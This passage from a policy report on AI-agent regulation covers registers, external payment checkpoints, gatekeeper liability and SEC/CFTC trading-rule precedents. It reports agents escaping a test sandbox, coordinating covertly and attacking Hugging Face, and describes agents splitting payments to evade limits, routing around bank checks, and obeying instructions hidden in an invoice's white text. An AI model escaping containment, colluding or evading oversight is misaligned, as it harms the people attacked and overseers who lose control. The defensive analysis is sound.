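Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July as part of a larger legislative package. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes the bill's list as an FTC registry for "trusted" agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill keeps the main parts of the June draft, including the right to appoint an agent, access for registered agents, duties that nobody can waive, and the presumption in favour of certified providers. Penalties could still grow with the number of users affected, as they could in the June draft, which counted each affected user as a separate violation.

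One of the two large gaps the firm sees in the introduced bill is that it does not cover an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. Such an agent never reaches the interface where the platform would ask about registration. A provider that cannot register, or has lost its registration, could therefore have its agent operate the browser instead. The effect of the FTC's register would depend on whether platforms could recognise these agents and were allowed to block them.

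The bill also does not settle who pays when a properly authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a person who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not determine when an agent can bind its user to a contract, either. Under the June draft, according to Warner's office, the FTC would have set up a working group with other agencies to propose protections for businesses and the government against fraud, misuse and honest mistakes by agents. That would have postponed the question, and the July bill left it open. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

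### Registers in the EU, China and Singapore

The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a register of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Before selling such a system, the provider must enter its name and contact details, the system's intended purpose, a short account of the data the system uses and how it works, and whether it is still on the market. Most of the register is to be open to the public. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them.

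Registration under the Act is not approval. The provider must still ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, and authorities can order a dangerous system off the market whether or not it is registered. In one respect, though, the register has more force than the Estonian or American one. Public authorities must check that a high-risk system is registered and must not use it if it isn't, which gives providers that sell to government another reason to register.

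Few agents will appear in the register simply because they are agents. An agent that pays a heating firm's supplier and phones its customers has no high-risk purpose, but it would be doing high-risk work if the firm asked it to rank job applicants. The register is based on the assumption that a provider can state a system's purpose before selling it, but a general agent's purpose may change with the next instruction.

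China has required some AI services to register since 2022. Companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion must file details with the authorities, including the type of algorithm and an assessment of its risks, and display the filing number to users. China extended this requirement to generative AI services in 2023. These filings describe a company's service and don't distinguish one user's agent from another's. China now plans a registration platform and identity standards for agents themselves.

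Singapore has so far chosen guidance. In January 2026 the government published a framework for agentic AI that advises organisations to limit what their agents can do and to keep humans accountable for them. The framework doesn't create a register, so organisations don't have to file anything, and an authority has no entry it could remove.

### What a register should list

Registers of companies and aircraft work because companies and aircraft last for years and can be counted. An agent may exist for only ten minutes and copy itself many times, so a register has to list something more stable or accept an enormous number of entries. What the register lists also determines who suffers when an authority removes an entry.

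| What the register lists | Example | If the heating firm's agent makes 50 copies | Who loses out on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, with one agent | Estonia's agent code | One entry, if copies may share a code | That person, though agents work without a code |
| A provider | AI AGENT Act | No new entry | Every customer of the provider |
| An AI system | EU register | No new entry | Every user, if authorities withdraw the system |
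| A running instance | The IDs of Chan and colleagues, if an authority listed them | 50 new entries | One session |
| A company that AIs run | Proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib | No new entry if the copies work for the same company | The company and its owners |

Listing instances would be the most precise option, but an entry can quickly lose its value. If an authority bars one copy of a fraudulent agent, its owner can start another with the same instructions a second later. Barring the provider would stop both copies, but it would also stop the heating firm's agent and perhaps a million others, so an authority might hesitate to do it, especially to a large provider.

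These counts can differ widely, as an attack in July 2026 showed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI reported five days later that the agents were its own.

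One entry for OpenAI would have been much more useful than 700 entries to anyone who wanted to know whom to hold responsible. Warner cited the attack when presenting the AI AGENT Act, but the bill's register would hardly have prevented it. The agents were not shopping for a consumer and had not asked for access through an official interface, and agents that have escaped from a test are unlikely to disclose their registration.

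Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would describe the link to OpenAI as thin identity, since it ties the acts of all 700 agents to the organisation behind them. The link still holds when agents are copied or merged, as long as they all have the same principal. It also holds when an agent disappears, because the authority can still pursue the principal. If agents of different principals merge their work, the authority has to divide responsibility among those principals, as courts already do when several humans cause an accident.

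Thick identity, which separates agents by their goals, is much harder to record in a register. Two copies of the heating firm's agent might start with the same goal but end up with different ones after one copy reads a forged invoice. Nobody would notice when the register needed a second entry. For now, it may be sensible to do without thick identity and fine or sue the people responsible. Arbel and colleagues want it for a future where agents act so independently that penalties for their owners no longer change what the agents do.

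### Companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A shop that dealt with an A-corp would know which company it could sue, and the company's human owners would supply thin identity.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge from an A-corp's ownership of property. The AIs that control the company's money have a reason to keep out any AI that would spend it on something else. They would share control only with AIs whose goals fit theirs, so the company would end up with a group of AIs that act together. An authority could fine the company without counting the copies inside, and the AIs in charge would have a reason to avoid another fine.

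This is an ingenious way to avoid defining an agent, but it requires AIs that care about keeping resources and plan accordingly. The heating firm's agent follows its instructions and probably has no lasting interest in the firm's bank balance. A fine would affect it only through the owner or the deployer, who could change its instructions. For such an agent, an A-corp would offer little beyond an ordinary company that uses an AI.

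People already set up shell companies with hardly any assets, use them for fraud and abandon them. If forming an A-corp were cheap, a fraudster could create one for every forged invoice and lose almost nothing when a court took its property. The state could require each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of money, but this would also make legitimate experiments more expensive.

### Whether registration must be compulsory

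Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they would require agents to register and businesses to verify an agent's registration before dealing with it. Registration would then be a real permission to act, because an unregistered agent could not lawfully deal with any business, not just the largest platforms.

One argument for making registration compulsory is that, under a voluntary scheme, honest principals would bear the cost of registering while fraudsters would stay away. Shops would have little reason to turn away unregistered agents if most of them had money to spend and could go to a competitor. The figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite also support compulsion, since most organisations don't yet give agents their own identities, even though the organisations would benefit from doing so.

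But voluntary schemes sometimes spread widely. Most websites now have a security certificate, although no general law required them to get one. Free certificates helped, and a handful of browser makers made certificates worth having by warning users about sites without one. Large platforms, banks and phone carriers could do something similar for agents.

Whether they would do so depends largely on who bears the loss. A bank that has to refund stolen money has a good reason to ask for registration. The owner of a badly protected home router has much less reason, because when an agent uses that router to attack a defence contractor, the contractor bears most of the harm. The claim that voluntary adoption will fall short is therefore most convincing when the harm falls on outsiders. It is weaker for payments, where a legislator could reasonably wait to see what the banks do.

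Kevin Werbach's tiered register lies between the two. It attracts deployers mainly by offering legal protection, which is valuable to a company that expects lawsuits but worthless to a criminal who expects never to be found. The surety bond in the full tier would still help the victims of registered agents, because the money would be available even if the deployer went bankrupt or disappeared. The bond would also make throwaway companies more expensive, which the A-corp does not do.

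The reward under the AI AGENT Act is instead access that a platform can't easily refuse. This could be worth more than protection from lawsuits to a small provider that a dominant shop would otherwise shut out. It is worth much less to a provider whose agent can already click through the shop's website like a human.

Making every business verify every agent would close some of these gaps, but it would put a considerable burden on small businesses. A village bakery that takes orders online, for example, would break the law by selling a cake to an unregistered agent. Warner's threshold of 50 million customers exempts the bakery, but agents turned away by large platforms could still use smaller ones. A legislator could instead apply the duty to risky services of any size, such as money transfers, and exempt low-risk sales like the bakery's.

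Even then, a business can only verify a registration if it knows it is dealing with an agent. Honest agents can identify themselves, but a fraudster's agent will type at human speed and claim to be the account holder. To enforce the duty strictly, the bank would have to make every customer prove they are human, including those who have never used an agent. Otherwise it has to judge the transfer by its amount, its destination and how well it fits the account's history, and those checks work the same whether or not the sender is on a register.

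## How a check on the action itself works

To stop a payment, a bank needs a moment at which it can still refuse, some facts about the payment and a rule to apply to them. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the last such moment the execution boundary. The checkpoint is whatever does the checking there. For the heating firm's invoice, it is part of the bank's payment system.

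### One payment from request to outcome

When the agent asks the bank to pay, the checkpoint reads the request's parameters, the details that distinguish this payment from others. These are mainly the amount and the recipient's account. If an agent tried to send customer records to another company, the kind of data would matter most. For phone calls, the checkpoint would also look at the rate, meaning how many calls the agent has made in the past hour.

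*RATION* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may access, sorts the limits a user might state into three forms. A value constraint lists what is allowed, such as one account number. A per-action limit caps a figure within a single request, and a total limit caps the number of requests or their sum. Suppose the heating firm's owner and the bank agree that the agent may pay known suppliers up to 5,000 euros per invoice and 8,000 euros a week, and that it has already spent 1,500 euros this week. The bank could then apply this rule to the genuine invoice and to the one with the fraudster's account number hidden in white text:

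| The bank asks, in this order | If the answer is no | Genuine invoice | Altered invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the request give an amount, an account and an invoice number? | Refuse | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is this invoice still unpaid? | Refuse | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Is the account the one on file for this supplier? | Hold the payment and ask the owner | Yes | No, so the bank contacts the owner |
| 4. Is the amount 5,000 euros or less? | Ask the owner | Yes, 4,000 | Not reached |
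| 5. Does the week's total stay within 8,000 euros? | Delay until next week | Yes, 5,500 | Not reached |
| 6. All answers are yes | | Pay | Not reached |

The bank only compares account numbers, so it doesn't have to notice that a fraudster has fooled the agent.

A checkpoint can also cap a request. A phone carrier could sensibly let 20 of the 50 calls through in the first hour, though paying 3,000 euros of a 4,000-euro invoice would not satisfy the supplier. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a system for overseeing many different agents at once, similarly lets a checkpoint rewrite a risky action, as well as deny it or pass it on for review.

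Asking a human is the most disruptive outcome, so the rule has to use it sparingly. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes giving an agent standing permission to read files or make reversible changes, but requiring fresh human approval for anything irreversible, including payments and disclosures of data. The owner would have to approve every invoice, which is safe but removes much of the reason for using an agent. Requiring approval only for payments above 5,000 euros would mean fewer interruptions but some risk. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, suggest grouping related requests, so the owner might approve a week's invoices together, with each account and amount shown.

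An approval can also become outdated if the agent changes the amount after the owner has agreed, or if the owner withdraws consent before the bank pays. Wu and colleagues therefore tie each decision to the exact final request, the evidence for it and the time, and let the agent use the resulting permission only once. In each of 100 trials of a prototype for financial transfers, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded. They don't claim that such a check can establish whether the evidence is true. For example, a fraudster who first persuades the bank to change the account on file would pass the check.

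If the bank pays but its confirmation never reaches the agent, the agent may try to pay again. Question 2 stops the second payment if it carries the same invoice number. Ordinary software repeats a failed request exactly, but Zhou and Zhang warn that an AI agent may make a new plan and split the payment or use a different tool, so the second attempt no longer resembles the first.

### Why the checkpoint sits outside the agent

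The deployer could build the same rule into the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, call this the most common approach and structurally the weakest. One fault can disable both the agent and the check, and the team that wants the agent to work better can also loosen the check. In a dispute, the bank would have little reason to trust the agent's own record. If the check is only an instruction to the AI model, the white text on the invoice might cause the model to ignore it.

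Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is piloting an external checkpoint with customers, and they report no measured results. They concede that internal checks are enough when an agent has a few fixed tasks and no outsider needs proof of what it did. They argue that an external checkpoint should refuse everything if it breaks down. A technical fault at the bank would then leave a supplier unpaid.

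Wei and Xiong put the case for an external checkpoint in mathematical form. Before the task begins, the principal grants a set of permitted effects, *C*, such as paying 4,000 euros into the supplier's account. For each request *c*, a contract κ(*c*) lists every effect the request could have. The checkpoint permits the request only if

κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*,

meaning that every possible effect is among the permitted ones. The white text can change what the agent requests, but it can't change *C*, which reaches the checkpoint separately with a digital signature.

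The result assumes that the contracts cover every real effect and that every effect passes through a checkpoint. It also protects the owner only to the extent that *C* is narrow. If the owner has allowed payments to any account, *C* includes the fraudster's.

#### Reaching a service and using it

Companies often control which services an agent can reach. But as Oswal and Cadeddu note, giving an agent access to a payment service does not specify which payments it may make. The amount and the recipient are inside the request, so a control based only on the destination does not check them.

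Zhou and Zhang show how a restriction can be lost between the system that records it and the service that carries out the action. A user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice, and the system correctly records her as the only recipient. It then issues a credential that only states that the agent may send mail. Even though each component works correctly, the mail service would accept the same credential for sending the summary to Bob. Similarly, a token for "payments" omits the heating firm's limits, which leaves the firm's agent open to the confused deputy problem unless the bank already has those limits.

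Many services for agents don't check who is calling. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 working servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. About 41% exposed their tools without any authentication.

### Making someone run the check

A bank that loses nothing when its customer pays a fraudster has little reason to build a careful checkpoint. The law can give it one by making it a gatekeeper, a third party that must refuse its service to certain acts or pay for the consequences. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it but might be able to prevent it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman's answer has four conditions:

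1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers themselves.
2. Gatekeepers lack sufficient private incentives to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and wherever else they could take their business.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

A forged invoice meets the first condition if the police will never find the fraudster. The second condition fails where the bank must refund its customers anyway. A duty would meet the third only if it bound every bank, because fraudsters would avoid any single bank that checked carefully. The fourth limits what the law can reasonably demand. A bank can compare account numbers almost for free, but somebody would have to read the firm's correspondence to find out whether it ordered the boiler parts.

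Cheaper monitoring makes the fourth condition easier to meet. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that a broad liability shield for online platforms is no longer economically justified, partly because platforms can now prevent harm with automated monitoring and partly because they can profit from bad actors. According to *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, intermediaries that carry, host or index content have allowed US courts and legislators to regulate lightly while still curbing the worst online harms.

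Gatekeepers can also become too powerful. *The New Gatekeepers* examines rules that make firms inspect other businesses and punish violations. These rules help regulators who are short of resources, but badly designed ones give the firms unaccountable authority. If a bank were liable for every fraud it missed but not for honest payments it blocked, it would probably block too many honest payments, and a small firm whose payment to an unusual supplier was blocked would have little recourse.

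### The limits that programming interfaces already set

Some checks on actions already exist without any new law. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that critics of AI agents overlook application programming interfaces, or APIs, through which programs make requests to one another. The owner of an API decides what information a request must contain and can refuse the request. Fines don't deter software as they would a human agent, so Desai and Riedl think such technical limits may control it better than penalties.

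The main example is a historian who asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. One reference is a rare book that two sellers' pricing algorithms have driven up to $24 million, as happened with a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. The agent orders it, and the shop's API passes the charge to the card company's API, which declines it because it exceeds the historian's credit limit. The agent can only report that it failed to buy the book.

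The credit limit stops the book purchase because the price is absurd. Desai and Riedl also mention a Washington Post reporter whose agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without asking. The card company let that purchase through and notified the reporter, who could still have tried to cancel it. A forged invoice for 4,000 euros could also get through, because the amount is plausible. An API can enforce a precise limit only if someone sets one.

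Many of the safeguards in the article are also identity-based. Desai and Riedl expect an agent trying to make a bomb threat to have trouble because commercial calling services require an authenticated account. This requirement may well deter the caller, but it does so by recording who holds the account, and the service doesn't need to monitor the call. Their argument therefore supports using both kinds of rule more than relying on action checks alone.

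### What gets past a single check

A checkpoint that judges each act separately can miss an act that bypasses it, an act missing from its list, a set of acts that are harmless alone but harmful together, or a large act split into small ones. Keeping a history of earlier acts helps with some of these failures but not others.

If the bank refuses a transfer, the agent might instead pay with a card saved in the owner's browser. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that an agent controlling a whole computer can do whatever its user could, so it can get around limits based on which APIs it knows. They expect authentication to stop such agents, but the owner's browser may already be logged in. Wu and colleagues don't guarantee that every route an agent could take passes through their boundary, and leave that to whoever installs the system.

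A history kept at the bank can't prevent this, because the bank never sees the card payment. The owner may discover it later by comparing the card statement with the agent's approved payments. Wei and Xiong propose keeping passwords and card details with a separate custodian that makes approved requests for the agent. The agent then can't bypass the check by using those details itself, unless it finds another copy.

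Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any kind of act that its operator has not defined and records the attempt. It keeps one entry for each kind of act, because a refused agent may keep retrying and flood the log. It stores the names of the parameters but not their values, which could be sensitive. The operator can then decide whether to define the act and use the record to help write the rule, while the refusal protects the firm in the meantime.

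Refusing everything unlisted is practical at a bank, which offers only a few services. It is much harder for email, where the single act "send a message" could deliver a thank-you note or a forged order to the bookkeeper. The effects of a listed act can also change. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to another company while its name and inputs stay the same. They propose that each tool come with an explicit description of its effects, which would need updating whenever the tool changed.

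Acts that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined. For example, one agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and another to post messages in a chat, but pasting the file into the chat would be harmful. *OpenAgentFlow* therefore judges each pending act using the session's history and the source of the data. *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns the usual order of an agent's steps from its logs and checks that each new step follows a permitted path. Such a check could catch an unusual combination, but it might also stop an agent that has found a better, harmless way to do its job.

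Checking an agent's past actions fixes this failure only if one checkpoint sees all the steps and has a rule against the combination. In the fraud that combines phone calls and transfers, the carrier has records of the calls and the bank has records of the transfers. A paper on securities fraud, presented by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010), treats the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a deal as a web of gatekeepers whose work interacts. The carrier and the bank could form such a web only if they shared records and could tell that both agents worked for the same person.

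An agent can get around a limit on single actions by splitting a large action into small ones. If it needs approval for payments above 5,000 euros, it can send three payments of 4,900 euros instead. People did this with cash long before AI agents, and US law makes such "structuring" an offence when its purpose is to evade reporting rules. Checking a running total against a limit is a good remedy. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) tested this by telling an agent to move 600 units despite a daily limit of 500, and to split the transfers if necessary. The agent moved 350 and then tried to move 300 more. The checkpoint refused the second transfer because it would have brought the total to 650.

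### Why a running total needs an identity

A total can still fail if two requests arrive together. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item and an agent that delegates the purchase to two others, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, and the user gets two items. The remedy is to check the shared limit and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, so that the second agent finds nothing left. Wei and Xiong prove that if *B* is the budget and the system always maintains

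reserved + spent ≤ *B*,

then no number of agents, retries or simultaneous requests can exceed the budget for that task.

But a principal can start more tasks, and if each of *n* tasks gets a fresh budget *B*, the agents can spend *nB* in total. Ten tasks with budgets of 5,000 euros each allow 50,000 euros of spending, even though every checkpoint has applied its rule correctly. Wei and Xiong would therefore add a rolling budget for the principal across all tasks.

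To apply that budget, the checkpoint has to recognise the same principal each time. If it doesn't, the total restarts at zero, and if new identifiers are free, a fraudster can make *n* as large as they like. The identifier must therefore last longer than the period of the limit, and it must be hard for one principal to get many of them. An ID for each session, as Chan and colleagues propose, would be too short-lived by itself. The heating firm's bank account would work, because the bank's know-your-customer check makes it difficult to open fifty accounts under invented names.

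The identifier can be a number that doesn't reveal the owner's name to the checkpoint, as long as someone else ensures that one person can't collect many numbers. A bank can also attach the history to the recipient and count how many strangers have paid into a new account today, without knowing anything about their agents. That would help against a thief who drains many accounts into one. But the recipient's account number is itself a stable identifier, and a thief with a hundred receiving accounts could stay under the limit on each.

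An action-based rule can work without identifying the agent only if each action is checked separately. A bank can refuse a payment with a wrong account number whoever sends it, but to enforce a limit of 8,000 euros a week, it must know which payments came from the same sender.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes using the history differently, to limit how many acts an agent may take in a row without a human. The position paper is mainly about human extinction and irreversible catastrophes. Some existing rules treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of danger, but Osogami argues that this misses agents that become more capable by reasoning and planning while they work.

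Under the proposal, developers first exclude acts that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining act should be safe under normal conditions, but thousands of them in a carefully planned sequence may not be. In its simplest form, the rule lets an agent take *T* acts in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 acts carries very low risk. After *T* acts, the agent must consult a human. Regulators might count only acts that affect the outside world, such as API calls, and not the agent's reasoning steps.

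A developer or deployer would submit the list of permitted acts, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. An authority would then decide whether to allow the agent. The rule counts acts, but it works much like a licence because it requires approval in advance and sets different limits for different types of agent.

The heating firm's errands show how this differs from checking each act. Paying the invoice and phoning the customers takes 51 acts, so an agent limited to 20 would have to stop after the payment and 19 calls, even if every call was lawful. But it could still pay a forged invoice as its first act. Osogami's limit is meant for dangers that nobody can describe in advance, unlike the bank's rule, which is for a danger somebody has already described.

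The hardest part is getting evidence of safety. If an agent can choose among only ten acts at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 acts, far too many to test. An authority would have to infer safety from a small sample, which might not include the clever, unusual sequences that worry Osogami. He acknowledges that length is not a direct measure of risk and presents the limit as a starting point for further research.

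Osogami also suggests that the agent could count its own acts and shut itself down, which puts the check back inside the agent. The bank could not easily do the counting, since it sees only one of the 51 acts. The deployer is better placed to count, but an agent could pass the work to a second agent just before reaching its limit. Osogami would therefore count the acts of cooperating agents together as an "action graph". A central controller could do this for its own agents, but independent agents would have to report their acts to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that work together by chance.

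## Securities and futures trading: registering traders and checking orders

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Both agencies had to decide how to treat software that acts on its own well before people gave AI agents access to their bank accounts. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), high-speed trading programs already accounted for more than half of US share volume by then, and order rates could exceed 1,000 a second.

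Trading programs placed orders too quickly for anyone to approve each one. They followed fixed rules, so a forged invoice couldn't change how they behaved, but they could repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed.

### The Market Access Rule

A firm must be a registered broker to join a US stock exchange, so a hedge fund that wants to trade there has to go through a broker. Each broker has an identifier, which the exchange uses to recognize whose orders are arriving. Many brokers let customers trade under the broker's identifier, which the SEC (2010) described as handing them a "special pass". Some let these orders reach the exchange unchecked. By one 2009 estimate, this "unfiltered" or "naked" access made up 38% of daily US share volume.

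The exchange could identify a responsible broker for every order, and the broker was legally liable for everything done under its identifier. But the broker might not know what a customer's program was doing and had no way to stop it. The SEC calculated that if such a program malfunctioned and sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. In September 2008, a flood of mistaken orders from one firm briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%.

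Brokers had some reason to check orders, because a customer's mistake could cost them money. Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker trading through it far exceeded its credit limits. But checking took time and customers wanted speed, so a careful broker could lose business to a careless one. Kraakman's argument for binding every gatekeeper at once fits this situation well.

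In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. Brokers must have controls that are reasonably designed to stop an order before it reaches the exchange if:

- it would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size is out of line, alone or together with other orders over a short period;
- it appears to duplicate an earlier order;
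- it would break a rule that applies before a trade, such as a trading halt or a ban on that customer trading that security;
- it comes from a person or account that the broker has not authorised.

The SEC did not set specific limits, since a broker for small savers needs different limits from a broker for high-speed traders. Most of the checks concern the order itself, but the credit limit applies to a customer's running total, so the broker must know which customer each order comes from.

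The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. Some brokers had relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls, which left the checks to the party whose program might fail. A broker may now pass specific regulatory checks to a customer only if that customer is also a registered broker and is better placed to perform them, and the first broker remains responsible.

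Several firms wanted the exchanges to check orders, since every order ends up there. The SEC allowed exchanges to add filters but kept brokers responsible for the checks. A good argument for that choice is that a broker can see a customer's orders on all the exchanges it connects to, while each exchange sees only the orders sent to it.

The SEC expected 1,375 brokers to spend a total of about $114 million in the first year and $113 million in each later year, or a little over $80,000 a year per broker. Building a system from scratch would cost about $270,000, and one commenter put the cost at more than $2 million a year. The SEC conceded that the rule might drive some small brokers to merge, but judged that protecting the market was worth it.

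### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Regulators knew Knight Capital Americas well. It was a registered broker and a member of FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, and it handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after the Market Access Rule began to apply to the firm, a software fault cost it more than $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, and a counter had stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked afterward.

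In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders. The code reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the work. When trading began on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to tell it when to stop.

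Knight was trying to fill 212 orders from small investors. In about 45 minutes, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

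Knight checked orders before they reached the program that divided them up, but it had no adequate check on the orders that came out. Comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it would have revealed the problem. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to the software sending the orders. Senior staff could watch the position grow on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limit.

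A more detailed registration would not have stopped any of this. But because Knight was registered, the SEC knew whom to pursue, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The penalty probably added little deterrence, since Knight had already lost $460 million from the error.

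A legal duty to check orders didn't prevent the failure at Knight either. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the order-sending program failed. Regulators who rely on checks therefore have to find out whether the checks work, because a firm's own assurance is weak evidence that they do.

Knight Capital's failure supports the case for checking an AI agent's payments at the bank. Even if a deployer correctly approves the owner's instruction to pay one invoice, the agent could still pay it forty times.

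### The rise and fall of Regulation AT

In December 2015 the CFTC's commissioners unanimously proposed rules that went further than the SEC's. *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), or Regulation AT, called for order checks by the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. It would also have required some firms that traded only their own money to register if they used algorithms and had a direct electronic connection to an exchange. Registered firms would have had to keep the source code of their trading programs and let the CFTC see it without a subpoena.

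The CFTC wanted to register trading firms mainly to gain authority over the firms themselves, rather than to collect information. It could then require them to check orders, test their software and join an industry body that could write further standards. It had considered leaving these requirements to the exchanges, which would have spared the firms from registering, but expected the exchanges to set different standards.

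Opponents thought a lighter form of identification would be enough. FIA, a futures industry association, suggested adding information to the audit trail, the record that exchanges keep of every order. Others pointed out that exchanges already used IDs for whoever operated a trading system, and that the CFTC could already obtain trading data.

The CFTC used those records to estimate the number of firms. It found about 350 that had sent automated orders in a sample, then added 20% for any it had missed, making 420. About 100 firms might have to register as traders, and around ten people at each would need to file an individual form. The proposal would also have covered 57 brokers and 15 exchanges.

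The CFTC estimated the cost of each requirement separately. For example, it estimated that describing how an exchange's system matches orders would take a lawyer 200 hours and cost each exchange $19,200 a year. For trading firms, the CFTC separated the direct costs of registration, such as membership and paperwork, from the indirect costs of the order checks that registration would require. A firm that already had good checks would mainly have paid the direct costs.

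Some commenters feared that thousands of people would have to register. The CFTC therefore added a volume threshold in its revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), which JD Supra reports as an average of 20,000 contracts a day over six months. The CFTC expected the revised rule to cover about 120 firms, roughly 50 of them new registrants. The law firm Katten doubted this estimate in *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal to Regulation AT* because the revision also broadened the definition of direct access. The new definition seemed to include customers whose orders passed through a broker's systems, even if a person at the broker handled them.

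A threshold like this would keep a register of AI agents to a manageable size, but 20,000 trades a day would exclude almost every household's agent.

The revision also reduced the three levels of checks to two and extended them to all electronic orders, including those that people enter by hand. Staff would have needed a vote of the commissioners before demanding source code. The industry still considered the rules too detailed and too expensive for the benefits.

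In June 2020 the CFTC voted 3–2 to withdraw the whole proposal. Its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) expressly rejected registration for additional kinds of traders and access to source code without a subpoena. Chairman Heath Tarbert objected to the assumption that automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading, and argued that a list of controls from 2015 would soon be out of date. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the source code provision a "likely unconstitutional" overreach.

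The dispute over source code may be less important for AI agents. A trading firm's code contains the strategy the firm hopes to keep secret, and an expert can read the code to see what the program will do. The behaviour of an agent built on a language model depends largely on billions of learned numbers and on the text it has just been given, so an inspector would learn much less from its code.

#### Three principles for exchanges

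The CFTC replaced the proposal with rules for exchanges, which it adopted by 4 votes to 1 in December 2020 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Under the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), an exchange must have rules for its traders to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions. It must also check every electronic order before the trade and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The exchange decides how to do this, as long as its methods are reasonable.

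Commissioner Rostin Behnam voted against the principles. He had complained that the draft "does not really do anything", because the CFTC itself believed exchanges already met most of the requirements. He cited the market for Eurodollar futures, a type of interest-rate contract, where the volume of data from trading activity reportedly grew tenfold in the autumn of 2019. Behnam thought compulsory limits on messages could have prevented this.

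The exchange responded to the Eurodollar episode by raising its penalties and disconnecting repeat offenders. Supporters of the principles could cite this as evidence that exchanges act without detailed orders from the CFTC. The response also lends a little support to identification, since an exchange can't recognise a repeat offender without knowing who sent the earlier messages.

The advocacy groups Better Markets and Americans for Financial Reform objected that exchanges and public regulators have different incentives. The CFTC replied that exchanges need orderly markets to keep their customers, and that it could enforce broad principles itself, as it had against a clearing house in 2019. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, accepted the final version as an "incremental step", although he had opposed withdrawing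 Regulation AT.

After seven years of argument, order checks remained in some form, but registration and access to source code did not. This is better evidence of what the industry would tolerate than of what works, because the CFTC never got to test registration. The industry did not object to identifying traders in order records, and had offered to do more of it as an alternative.

### The EU requires both

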